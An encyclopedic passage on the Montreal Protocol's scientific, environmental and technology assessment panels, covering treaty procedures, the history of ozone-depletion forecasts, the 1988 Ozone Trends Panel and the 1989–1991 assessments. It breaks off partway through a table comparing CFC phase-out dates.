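# The scientific, environmental and technology assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol

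## The ozone treaty and its three panels

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is an international treaty that limits the production and trade of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Its 198 parties include every member of the United Nations and the European Union itself. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, said that 99.5 per cent of these chemicals had been phased out. Three standing panels of experts advise the parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) studies the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (EEAP) studies the harm caused by thinning of the layer. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what industry could use instead of the controlled chemicals, and at what cost.

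Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins more than ten kilometres up, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2006). This ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Where the layer thins, more of that light reaches the ground. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group of the Parties* (2026) lists the effects scientists have warned of since the 1970s: more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, poorer harvests and damage to ocean life.

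Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. Manufacturers liked them as refrigerants and solvents for that reason, but it also means that they do not break down near the ground and eventually drift into the stratosphere, over perhaps two to five years. There, ultraviolet light splits the molecule and frees its chlorine. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, emerges intact from the cycle of reactions and can then destroy another. According to Infoplease's *III. Ozone FAQ*, one chlorine atom destroys more than 100,000 ozone molecules. Halons, which are fire-extinguishing gases, also release bromine, which is more destructive than chlorine. The Protocol lists halon-1301 as having ten times the ozone depletion potential of CFC-11, meaning that a kilogram of it destroys ten times as much ozone.

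Industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also contain chlorine but deplete ozone far less. The treaty gives HCFC-22 an ozone-depletion rating of 0.055, compared with 1.0 for CFC-11. Industry then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine or bromine and hardly affect ozone. But many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and since 2016 the parties have been bringing them under control too.

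### Two treaties, one fund and a yearly meeting

The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) commits its parties to joint research, monitoring and exchange of data, and to "appropriate measures" against activities that harm the layer, but it does not require them to give up any specific chemical. It also sets out a procedure for adopting protocols, which are separate agreements with specific duties. Governments used this procedure to agree the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol came into force on 1 January 1989, and its first list of controlled substances contained five CFCs and three halons.

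The Protocol caps each party's production and consumption of a listed chemical, usually at a percentage of the party's level in a baseline period. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without knowing how much gas is in the country's refrigerators. In the present text, the cap on CFC consumption for developed countries starts at the 1986 level, falls to a quarter of that level in 1994 and reaches zero in 1996. The parties can still permit production for uses they agree are essential.

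Developing countries follow a later timetable. Article 5 of the Protocol covers any developing country whose yearly consumption of the first listed chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person when it joined, or at any later time until 1999. Such a country, called an *Article 5 party*, got ten extra years to meet the early controls. Later controls have their own schedules. Limits on HFCs, for example, began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for a first group of Article 5 parties, and begin in 2028 for a second group.

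Article 5 parties also get money. At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays these countries' "agreed incremental costs", roughly the extra expense of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory for a different gas. Developed countries pay into it according to the United Nations scale of contributions, and every three years the parties decide how much it should hold, a decision they call the *replenishment*. If an Article 5 party cannot meet its obligations because funding or technology transfer has fallen short, it can notify the Secretariat. The other parties then may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

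All of these choices go to the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly conference that makes the treaty's decisions. The rules allow a vote on most matters of substance, but only after efforts to reach consensus have failed, and in practice the parties avoid voting. In July 2026, when a dispute over committee seats looked as if it might force a vote, the Secretariat's head, Megumi Seki, expressed hope for consensus. The parties then filled the seats by acclamation. A vote would have been the first in the Protocol's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

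Most of the preparation happens some months earlier in the Open-ended Working Group, which is called "open-ended" because any party may attend. Delegates question the panels there in person and work on draft decisions. More than 530 people registered for the July 2026 session in Bangkok. The parties have since agreed to try shortening the 2027 session from five days to four, with TEAP presenting its progress report online.

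### Adjustment and amendment

If scientists find that a chemical is more harmful than previously thought, how soon the treaty can require governments to act depends largely on whether it already lists the chemical.

If it is, the parties can tighten the controls by *adjustment*. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, the Secretariat must send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others voting. (An earlier wording of the article, which the Ozone Secretariat still publishes, instead required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the large users.) The decision binds every party,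 including any that opposed it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It takes effect six months after the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who is the treaty's depositary, circulates it, unless the parties choose another date.

In practice, adjustments have taken about eight months to enter into force after adoption. The parties adopted the first *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) in London on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991. A later set, which the United Nations circulated as *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995), dates from 7 December 1995 and took effect on 5 August 1996. Including the six months' notice, the shortest realistic time from formal proposal to binding law is a little over a year. The limits in an adjustment may apply long after it becomes binding. For instance, a 2007 adjustment brought forward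 the HCFC phase-out, but its first limit for Article 5 parties applied from 2013 and their phase-out date was 2030.

Controlling a chemical that the Protocol does not already list requires an *amendment*. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to the Protocol adopt the text, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and each state is then free to ratify it or stay out. Unless the parties set a different threshold, the amendment enters into force ninety days after two-thirds of them have accepted it, and then only for those that have.

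Delegates negotiated for seven years before adopting the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Protocol, on 15 October 2016. It needed only 20 ratifications, received them with more than a year to spare, and entered into force on 1 January 2019. Yet ten years after its adoption, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), which left 23 with no duty to cut HFCs. Almost all parties did eventually ratify the older amendments. States also have a trade incentive to ratify, because the Protocol treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical, and provides for bans on trading it with non-parties.

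The parties could control nitrous oxide only by amending the Protocol, which is slower than an adjustment, whatever the panels might report about the gas. It contains neither chlorine nor bromine, but it produces nitrogen compounds that also destroy ozone. At the July 2026 working group, Lesotho proposed asking SAP and TEAP for information on nitrous oxide, arguing that it was the last ozone-depleting substance outside the Protocol's control. Lesotho then withdrew the proposal but reserved the right to bring it back.

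The parties handle much of the treaty's business through ordinary decisions, which require neither procedure. They use these to set the size of the Fund, decide on exemptions for particular uses and give the panels new tasks. They adopted 22 decisions at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali.

### The panels and their questions

The panels exist because Article 6 requires the parties to review the treaty's controls at least every four years in the light of "available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information", and to convene experts beforehand to gather it. There were originally four panels, one for each kind of information. The United Nations Environment Programme organised them in 1988, and the parties approved them the following year. The technology and economics panels merged shortly after the 1990 meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Assessment Panels* (2004),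 and there have been three panels since.

A single product, say a refrigerator running on CFC-12, is enough to show how they divide the work.

SAP would ask how much ozone the escaping gas destroys, and how long the ozone layer needs to recover once the leaks stop. Its members are mostly atmospheric scientists. They also compare the gases measured in the air with the amounts governments report, which do not always match. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, have differed from the reported figures for some years, and in November 2026 the parties asked SAP to analyse the difference further.

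EEAP studies the effects of the extra ultraviolet light that a thinner ozone layer lets through. It assesses, for example, how many more cases of skin cancer a country should expect and whether crops such as wheat yield less. It also covers effects on eyes, forests, lakes and oceans, and on materials such as plastics and timber that weaken in strong sunlight.

For TEAP the question is what could replace CFC-12 in the refrigerator. A candidate has to cool properly and be safe in a kitchen, and somebody has to be able to afford it. The answers differ so much from one use to another that the panel relies on standing *technical options committees*, each with its own group of uses. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) listed five:

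- Foams, for the gases that manufacturers use to expand insulation and cushioning.
- Fire Suppression, for halons and their replacements, including the halon 1301 that airliners still carry.
- Medical and Chemicals, for the propellants in asthma inhalers and for a range of industrial chemical uses.
- Methyl Bromide, for a pesticide gas that growers and shippers use to fumigate soil and goods.
- Refrigeration, which also deals with air conditioning and heat pumps.

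This list has changed since 2004, when there were six committees, and is about to change again. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties decided to restructure the Medical and Chemicals committee. They also reduced reporting by the foams and methyl bromide committees to once every two years, unless the parties need something sooner.

The parties direct TEAP more closely than the other panels. Only TEAP works under terms of reference that the parties have adopted, which cover its membership and procedures. It also takes on many more requests between the four-yearly assessments. For some of these it sets up a *task force*, a group that answers one request and then dissolves.

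### What the panels may not do

The panels advise the parties, who make the decisions. No panel can put a chemical on the list, set a phase-out date, grant an exemption or spend the Fund's money. The parties even decide numbers that look purely scientific, such as the ozone depletion potentials in the treaty's annexes. These are legal values that governments use to add up their production and consumption. If SAP publishes a better estimate, the old figure stays in the annex until the parties adopt an adjustment.

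The treaty gives the panels' advice some formal weight. Adjustments and new listings are to be "based on the assessments" made under Article 6, so the parties are not supposed to legislate without hearing from their experts. But the parties "may decide" on these changes, and they have no duty to follow the advice. They also determine who sits on the panels and what the panels examine.

For the latest replenishment of the Fund, a TEAP task force estimated in May 2026 that Article 5 parties would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. Several donors objected at the working group in July. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the estimates to start from countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum the treaty allowed, and the United States called the scenarios "maximalist". TEAP replied that the parties had instructed it, in its terms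 of reference, to calculate reductions from the baseline. It conceded that it was optimistic to assume that all 19 Article 5 parties still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the Fund to match the needs that TEAP had identified.

By November the estimate had fallen only slightly, to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from Kigali. The parties negotiated into the early hours of the last Saturday and agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the lower figure. Of that, $335 million was left over from earlier years. The donors disputed the estimate's assumptions and had unspent funds to use up, so the gap does not show that TEAP had the needs wrong. The Protocol does not require the parties to explain why they chose a different number.

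## Ozone assessments before the treaty and the 1988 Ozone Trends Panel

Scientists wrote assessments of the ozone layer for more than a decade before the Protocol had its own panels. In mid-1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs could deplete stratospheric ozone. Governments then wanted to know how much ozone the world would eventually lose if factories kept making the gases. Few measurements existed to test the theory, so scientists had to calculate the loss.

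In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, did much of this work. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences on the Chlorofluorocarbon-Ozone* (1977) describes two reports that the Academy released on 13 September 1976, one on atmospheric chemistry and one on environmental effects. That year the Academy forecast an eventual ozone loss of 7.5 per cent. According to Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, a new Academy panel raised the forecast to 16.5 per cent in 1979. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone dispute, gives forecasts of 5 to 9 per cent from the Academy's March 1982 report and 2 to 4 per cent from its February 1984 report.

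These reports did not all assume the same emissions, which could explain part of the change in their estimates. Results from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California are easier to compare because its modellers repeated one calculation almost every year. They calculated how much ozone would change before settling at a new level if CFC-11 and CFC-12 emissions continued at the 1974 rate. Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues published the series of results in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment.

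| Year | Forecast of eventual ozone loss | Livermore calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | – | 14% |
| 1976 | US Academy: 7.5% | – |
| 1977 | – | 7% |
| 1979 | US Academy: 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981 | World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and US agencies: 5–9% | 5% |
| 1982 | US Academy: 5–9% | – |
| 1984 | US Academy: 2–4% | 4% |
| 1985 | WMO, NASA and others: 5–9% | 7% |

### Why the forecasts moved

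Most of the changes in the forecasts came from new laboratory measurements of *rate constants*, which describe how fast reactions run. The most important were for reactions that control the amount of hydroxyl, a reactive fragment made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom. Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is held in hydrochloric acid, which is harmless to ozone, until hydroxyl reacts with the acid and releases the chlorine. Hydroxyl also converts nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone too, into harmless nitric acid. So whenever a revised rate constant raised the amount of hydroxyl in the models, the predicted ozone loss from CFCs rose and the predicted loss from nitrogen oxides fell.

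Livermore's other standard case, a large fleet of stratospheric aircraft emitting nitric oxide, shows the same effect in reverse. In 1974 the modellers calculated that the fleet would cause a 10 per cent ozone loss. In 1978 they calculated a 4 per cent gain, and in 1981 a 7 per cent loss. Johnston and colleagues called for measurements of hydroxyl at altitudes between 20 and 30 kilometres, where the forecasts were most sensitive to it.

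Two modellers, Stolarski and Douglass, estimated the uncertainty directly by running NASA's Goddard model 329 times, each time drawing the rate constants at random from within their margins of error. At the CFC emissions of the time, the average ozone loss was 6.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.5, so almost no loss and a loss of nearly 12 per cent were both plausible. They then discarded every run that contradicted measurements of three gases at 25 kilometres. The remaining 125 runs gave an average loss of 3.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.2.

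The forecasts in the table come from models that treat the atmosphere as a single average column of air. When modellers added latitude, they got larger ozone losses overall, especially in temperate and polar regions. The forecasts also depended on assumptions about other gases, and assumed increases in these gases made the predicted losses smaller. With chlorine at about 8 parts per billion, the column models gave losses of 3 to 9 per cent. When the modellers also doubled methane and carbon dioxide and raised nitrous oxide by a fifth, the results ranged from a loss of 5.2 per cent to a gain of 0.2 per cent.

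### Rival reports

In 1979, while the American panel was doubling its forecast, a British government report described such estimates as being of doubtful significance, according to Jacobs. Governments could therefore cite whichever assessment supported their position on CFC controls. The United States had already banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978 and wanted other countries to follow.

Small groups of scientists also wrote short international summaries at one-week meetings. Robert Watson, a British-born chemist who took over NASA's upper-atmosphere research programme in 1980, thought that having so many reports weakened all of them. Lambright (2005), in *NASA and the Environment*, quotes him as recalling that policymakers dwelt on the differences even when the reports "said basically the same thing".

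Falling forecasts also made delay easier to defend. In 1984, the year of the Academy's lowest figure, Watson sided with industry in asking for more research before further bans. Critics remembered the swings for years. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine, said the predictions had "fluctuated wildly", which was true of the decade up to 1984.

### One assessment with seven sponsors

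Watson's solution was a joint report. In 1982 he persuaded two other US agencies and the WMO to sponsor NASA's assessment, and he recruited more sponsors for the next one, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. Its title page lists seven, including the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission and the West German research ministry.

According to *Introduction and Science Summary*, by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues, about 150 scientists from eleven countries contributed to the assessment. They held more than 30 small meetings between November 1984 and May 1985 to prepare the drafts, and 32 people met in Les Diablerets, Switzerland, in July 1985 to review them. Nineteen of the 32 were chapter chairs, so to a large extent the authors were reviewing one another's work, though eight senior scientists joined them.

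The organisers reviewed published forecasts, but these used too many different assumptions to compare, so the organisers also wrote standard scenarios and asked modelling groups to run them with the same rate constants. Six groups, including one at DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, ran the column models. None calculated a gain in ozone with emissions held constant at the 1980 rate.

Karen Litfin, a political scientist whom Lambright quotes, judged the reasons for the broad international participation "more political than scientific". Watson and his allies wanted to counter the complaint that the work was only American research, and they invited some scientists who had little to contribute, hoping to stir interest in their home countries.

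### What the assessment did to the negotiations

Parson (2003) argues throughout *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, including in "Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons", that authoritative assessments changed how governments and firms behaved when the underlying research had not. He argues that negotiators may feel free to ignore a scientific claim even when it is well known and well supported. Once a body they all recognise has endorsed the claim, it is harder to ignore, and there are fewer positions that anyone can defend in public.

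The forecasts fit this argument fairly well. The 1985 range of 5 to 9 per cent was the same as in the 1981 assessment, so governments were not moved by a new headline number. The 1985 assessment could also be firmer about growth in CFC use. With chlorine at 15 parts per billion, and after allowing for the other gases, the column models still gave losses of 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. It was therefore much harder to argue that decades of growth would be safe than to dispute the harm from current emissions.

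But if the number had not changed, the discovery of the ozone hole, rather than the assessment, might have moved governments. A British Antarctic Survey team led by Joseph Farman published the discovery in May 1985, reporting a springtime ozone loss of around 40 per cent over Antarctica. The assessment came out while news of the hole was spreading, during a 17-month break in treaty talks that ended in December 1986, so the timing cannot separate their effects.

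Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), gives the hole much more weight than Parson does. She argues that it made precaution seem reasonable before anyone had established the cause. She also argues that scientists and officials who could translate research for politicians shaped how governments understood it. Reiner Grundmann's *Transnational Environmental Policy* (2001) also stresses both the hole and the fact that governments acted without a scientific consensus. In 1992, Peter Haas credited an "epistemic community", a network of experts and officials with shared beliefs who gained influence inside governments and UNEP.

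Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, partly supports Parson. In testimony to the US Senate, Benedick (2005) recalled the ozone hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The hole was therefore a poor formal basis for a treaty, though it may still have frightened people, and Lambright reports that it was very much on the negotiators' minds. Benedick also described the models as often contradictory, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an assessment had settled the debate.

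Haas's account fits the careers of Watson and Daniel Albritton, a US government atmospheric scientist, who together advised the American delegation, but it is less consistent with Watson's support for delay in 1984.

No calculation in the 1985 assessment leads to the 50 per cent cut that the treaty called for. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to eliminate 95 per cent of CFCs, President Reagan's science adviser wanted no regulation until the science was firmer, and the administration compromised on half. Parson's argument is more convincing about which positions the assessment made hard to defend than about how the parties chose among the rest.

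### The satellite dispute

Donald Heath, who worked on NASA's satellite measurements, told Congress that global ozone had fallen by 4 per cent in seven years. Watson, also at NASA, testified that the evidence did not support this. In October 1986 NASA and four partner organisations set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether the existing measurements showed a decline. Watson chaired the panel, and more than 100 scientists took part.

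Heath's evidence came from two instruments on the Nimbus-7 satellite. The satellite had recorded very low ozone over Antarctica before Farman published, but NASA scientists had wrongly dismissed those readings as errors. They now had to decide whether to trust its global figures.

The instruments measured ozone by comparing ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere with light coming directly from the Sun. They viewed the Sun using a *diffuser plate*, which sunlight slowly degraded. If the plate degraded faster than scientists assumed, the error in their correction would grow each year and look like a trend in ozone. Both instruments used the same plate, so the agreement between them did little to confirm their readings.

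Watson, Albritton and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the panel's report, concluded that the satellite data could not be used to determine the rate of instrument ageing. They rejected the reported global losses of about 1 per cent a year as "erroneously large". Bowman (1988), in *Global Trends in Total Ozone*, interpreted the same record differently and found global losses about twice the estimated uncertainty.

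### Rebuilding the ground records

This left the ground stations, and most of the useful ones had a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument whose basic design dates from the 1920s. It compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs fairly strongly and one that it barely absorbs. The more ozone overhead, the weaker the first is relative to the second. Observers normally use two such pairs so that the effects of haze roughly cancel.

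The published records were unreliable. *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements*, by Rowland, Angell and colleagues, reported that when a station recalibrated its instrument, it usually applied the new settings only to later readings and did not correct the earlier ones. A problem of this kind caused a sharp break in the record from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in 1976–77. The world data centre in Toronto could not repair such breaks because only the stations had authority to change their data, and few had the staff to do so. International comparisons of the instruments showed average deviations of about 2 per cent, close to the size of the trend the panel was looking for.

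The panel therefore corrected each station's monthly averages using calibration records and routine lamp tests. To find unrecorded recalibrations, it compared each station's readings with those of neighbouring stations, with temperatures in the lower stratosphere and with satellite readings taken overhead. The satellite comparison could work even though the satellite's readings were drifting, because the drift was gradual and a recalibration shows up as a jump. The panel called the results "provisionally revised" because a full revision would have meant going back to every daily reading in the stations' log books.

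The panel corrected the satellite readings only after that, by tying them to the ground network. The network was a reasonably reliable basis for the correction because its reference instrument, Dobson No. 83, had held its calibration to within about half a per cent from 1972 to 1987.

### Separating natural cycles from a trend

Ozone also varies naturally, so the panel's statistical model included terms for the eleven-year solar cycle and the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of just over two years in the winds high above the equator. One version added a term for the atmospheric nuclear tests of the early 1960s, which may have lowered ozone. The panel then fitted a straight-line change beginning in 1970 to the remaining variation.

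The important choice was to fit a separate line for each month. Two-dimensional models had led the scientists to expect larger changes at high latitudes, and an annual average could hide a loss confined to winter. For the belt from 53 to 64 degrees north, a single year-round line gave a loss of 0.14 Dobson units a year with a standard error of 0.13, hardly distinguishable from no change. (A Dobson unit measures the ozone in a vertical column of air; the world average is about 300.) The monthly lines for the same belt showed a clear loss in winter and none in July:

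| Latitude | January | March | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–64°N | −1.84 ± 0.50 | −1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.00 ± 0.22 |
| 40–52°N | −0.56 ± 0.45 | −1.33 ± 0.55 | −0.43 ± 0.20 |
| 30–39°N | −0.42 ± 0.30 | −0.72 ± 0.38 | −0.23 ± 0.18 |

*Change in ozone, in Dobson units a year, from 1970 to 1986, with standard errors (Rowland and colleagues).*

The January loss in the northern belt totaled about 31 units over the 17 years, in a region where ozone averaged around 360 units over the year. The panel also repeated the analysis with data starting in 1957 instead of 1965, including a term for nuclear tests. The average losses were smaller in all three belts, by more than half in the southernmost, but the northern winter loss remained.

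Watson and colleagues estimated that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had declined by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent over the full year and by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent from December to March. Modellers had calculated winter losses of only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent between 30 and 60 degrees. The panel said that the observed changes "may be due wholly, or in part" to gases such as CFCs. Ground records were inadequate for the tropics and for the Southern Hemisphere outside Antarctica, so the panel made no claim from them about those regions.

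The corrected satellite data showed that ozone fell by 2 to 3 per cent over most of the globe between 1978 and 1985. But solar activity had declined from its maximum to its minimum over almost the same period, and in theory that alone would have reduced ozone by 0.7 to 2 per cent.

Heath was right that global ozone was declining, but he overestimated the rate. NASA later recalibrated one of the two instruments, and *Global average ozone change from November 1978 to May 1990* reported a global loss of 3.5 per cent over eleven years, in agreement with measurements from 39 Dobson stations. That is a little over half the yearly rate he had described to Congress.

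### The Antarctic findings and the reaction

The ozone losses over Antarctica were too large for these corrections to matter much. The panel reported that springtime ozone had fallen by more than 50 per cent in the total column, and by 95 per cent at some altitudes between 15 and 20 kilometres. It concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible. Antarctic weather isolated a mass of very cold air in which the chlorine could destroy ozone.

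The panel could be this definite because of research flights in August and September 1987. Instruments on a converted spy plane measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, the active form of chlorine, together in the stratosphere, and the readings showed that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. Watson and Albritton took preliminary results to Montreal during the final negotiations, but the scientists did not announce their full findings until October, after governments had agreed the treaty.

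When the panel announced its conclusions in March 1988, the northern losses caused more surprise than the Antarctic ones because they lay over populated countries, from about the latitude of Cairo northward. DuPont said it would stop making CFCs as soon as substitutes were available, President Reagan signed the Protocol on 5 April, and in August the EPA ordered the cuts that the treaty required.

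The panel was not responsible for all of this, since the treaty's terms had been agreed six months before its announcement and the US Senate approved the treaty in the same month as the announcement. The findings were more relevant to whether a 50 per cent cut was enough. Early in 1989 the European Community decided to phase out CFCs by the end of the century, and President George H. W. Bush endorsed the same goal if alternatives could be found.

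### What the treaty panels inherited

The first panels under the Protocol reported in 1989. WMO and UNEP list that year's scientific assessment in the same series as the reports of 1981, 1985 and 1988, and the treaty's scientists continued to write a single international report with many authors. Watson had never expected all the authors to agree, but he thought a single document could contain a range of views and still give governments a common starting point.

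He also held that scientists should present a united front to policymakers and be open about what they did not know. These aims can conflict, as his public disagreement with Heath had shown. The Trends Panel managed both by matching its wording to the strength of the evidence. Its report was firm about chlorine's role in Antarctica and tentative about the cause of the northern losses, so all its members could sign it without being equally sure of every finding.

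## Article 6 and the path from assessment to treaty decision

The Protocol's negotiators wrote a timetable for future assessments into the treaty rather than leaving them to energetic organisers like Watson. The reviews began in 1990 and take place every four years. The current text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* requires the parties to convene panels of qualified experts at least a year before each review and to decide their members and what they will examine. The panels then have a year to report their conclusions to the parties through the Secretariat.

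Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls but not to change them, and it contains no rule for weighing, for example, a scientific warning against a high cost.

The treaty calls for a review "at least" every four years, and UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) suggested convening the panels every two years if the science kept moving quickly. The panels reported again in 1991 and 1994, and have reported every four years since. The Ozone Secretariat counts nine full assessments from 1991 onwards, excluding the 1989 reports. The tenth is due at the end of 2026.

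The panels are now permanent, and the parties gave them more than three years for the tenth assessment, well beyond the one-year limit.

### The cycle from 2023 to 2027

The parties met in Nairobi in October 2023 and set the questions for the tenth assessment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/3* lists their instructions for each panel. SAP must cover the state of the ozone layer and newer concerns such as rockets, wildfires and proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. EEAP must assess, among other things, whether long-lived breakdown products of refrigerants are building up in water. TEAP's topics include leaks from chemical plants and alternatives to HFCs that work in very hot countries.

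Governments negotiate these lists. An unnumbered draft of the decision, *Potential areas of focus for the 2026 quadrennial reports*, listed seven topics for TEAP, and the adopted text listed eleven. One addition was whether making hydrofluoroolefins, a newer family of refrigerants, releases HFCs. Another was how rules on PFAS, a large group of persistent fluorinated chemicals, might affect the choice of substitutes.

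All three panels must submit their reports by 31 December 2026, and their co-chairs then write a joint synthesis. The draft decision set a deadline of 30 April 2027 for the synthesis, but under the adopted decision it is due only "in time for the Meeting of the Parties" later that year. In the previous cycle, the co-chairs met in London in April 2023 to prepare theirs. In July 2026 the refrigeration committee promised delegates that its forthcoming report would give fuller treatment to countries that use very small amounts of controlled chemicals.

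The Open-ended Working Group and the Meeting of the Parties will consider the reports in 2027. At their meeting that year, the parties also expect to choose the questions for the next assessment, due in 2030. In this cycle, about four years pass between the parties asking a question and the first annual meeting at which they can act on the full answer.

### Between the full reports

The panels also send the parties yearly updates. EEAP, TEAP and the technical options committees meet each year to prepare theirs. SAP does not hold a formal meeting for this, but its co-chairs consult one another and other scientists as needed.

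Delegates questioned TEAP's committees on three successive days at the July 2026 working group, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The fire suppression committee had projected that supplies of halon 1301 would run out around 2035, give or take four years, although aircraft now in production would depend on the gas for at least 50 years. Delegates from the European Union, Cameroon and the United States asked why a map in the committee's report covered only Europe. The committee replied that it had used the available data, and that better regional monitoring would let it locate the sources of emissions. The parties then closed the item without an immediate decision, with the option of returning to it in 2027.

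A decision the parties made in Copenhagen in 1992, and repeated in 2023, requires the panels to report any significant development that the panels think deserves the parties' attention. This standing duty lets the experts raise urgent matters and gives them some control over the agenda. However, TEAP may not campaign for a particular control measure, because its terms of reference, quoted in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer*, bar it from recommending policy.

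### The 1989 assessments and the London changes

The first panels worked to a tighter schedule, which the parties had calculated backwards from their London meeting in June 1990. The panels' original terms of reference, given in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, required them to finish their reports ten months before the meeting and the Secretariat to send out a consolidated version two months later. The parties needed this time because any proposal to tighten the controls required six months' notice.

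Technology and economics still had separate panels, so there were four reports. The technology panel had 110 experts from 22 countries, the economics panel had 24 experts, and the American Stephen Andersen helped to chair both. After the two panels merged to form the TEAP, one of its six committees covered economics.

The panel chairs drafted a synthesis of the four reports, but a working group of governments was responsible for completing it and for preparing proposals to change the treaty. Delegates therefore helped word the evidence on which they would base their proposals. For the next assessment, the panel chairs prepared the synthesis themselves.

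UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) concluded that the original treaty was too weak. Even if every country complied, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double. To close the Antarctic ozone hole, the parties would have to eliminate CFCs, halons and two chemicals the treaty did not yet list, carbon tetrachloride (used mainly to make CFCs) and methyl chloroform (a common solvent).

The parties agreed to phase out all of them, but they did not simply copy the technology panel's timetable.

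| Chemical | Technology panel, 1989: feasible by 2000 | London controls for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| The five listed CFCs | Cut of at least 95% | Cuts of 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997 and 100% in 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Full phase-out | Cuts of 85% in 1995 and 100% in 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | Cut of at least 90% | Cuts of 30% in 1995, 70% in 2000 and 100% in 2005 |
| Halons | No agreed timetable | Cuts of 50% in 1995 and 100% in 2000 |

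The parties went slightly beyond what the panel had called feasible for CFCs. The panel expected some demand to remain after 2000, mostly from old refrigeration equipment and car air conditioners, and to disappear over the next five to ten years. Most of the experts thought a complete phase-out of halons possible by 2005, but some thought it premature to set any schedule. The parties decided to phase halons out by 2000, except for essential uses. They were more cautious about methyl chloroform, requiring a 70 per cent cut by 2000 although the panel had thought 90 per cent feasible.

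Unlike the panels, UNEP's executive director had recommended specific controls. He proposed cutting all these chemicals by 95 per cent by 2000 and eliminating them by 2005. The parties chose an earlier final date for everything except methyl chloroform. He also wanted to bar any substitute with an ozone depletion potential above 0.02, which would have excluded HCFC-22, but in London the parties agreed only to a non-binding resolution calling for an end to HCFCs by 2040.

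The economics panel could not reliably estimate the global cost, but it judged that the benefits of protecting the ozone layer were "undoubtedly much greater". It also warned that developing countries would need financial help, and mentioned an international fund as one possibility. In London, the parties created the Multilateral Fund. The idea did not depend on the panel, because delegates had already scheduled separate talks on financing for August 1989.

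### The 1991 assessments and the Copenhagen changes

The parties asked for another assessment almost at once, telling the panels in June 1991 to examine an earlier phase-out, "for example by 1997". The panel chairs completed UNEP's *Synthesis* (1991) that November, a year before the Copenhagen meeting.

The Ozone Trends Panel had found its clearest northern ozone losses in winter, but the new scientific assessment reported the first evidence of significant losses in spring and summer, at middle and high latitudes in both hemispheres. Losses in those seasons mattered more for people's exposure to ultraviolet radiation because sunlight is stronger then. The scientists expected losses of about 6 per cent in summer and 10 per cent in winter by 2000, even if countries fully complied with the London controls.

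Substitutes had developed faster than the panels had predicted, and cost estimates had generally fallen. The chairs concluded that stricter controls were easier to justify than in 1989. They set out five increasingly strict options, described the technical and economic feasibility of each, and left the choice of schedule to the parties. In the table, the 1991 column shows the final dates in those options, and the other columns show the dates for developed countries in the two agreements.

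| Chemical | London, 1990 | Panel chairs' options, 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 2000 | 1997 | 1996 |
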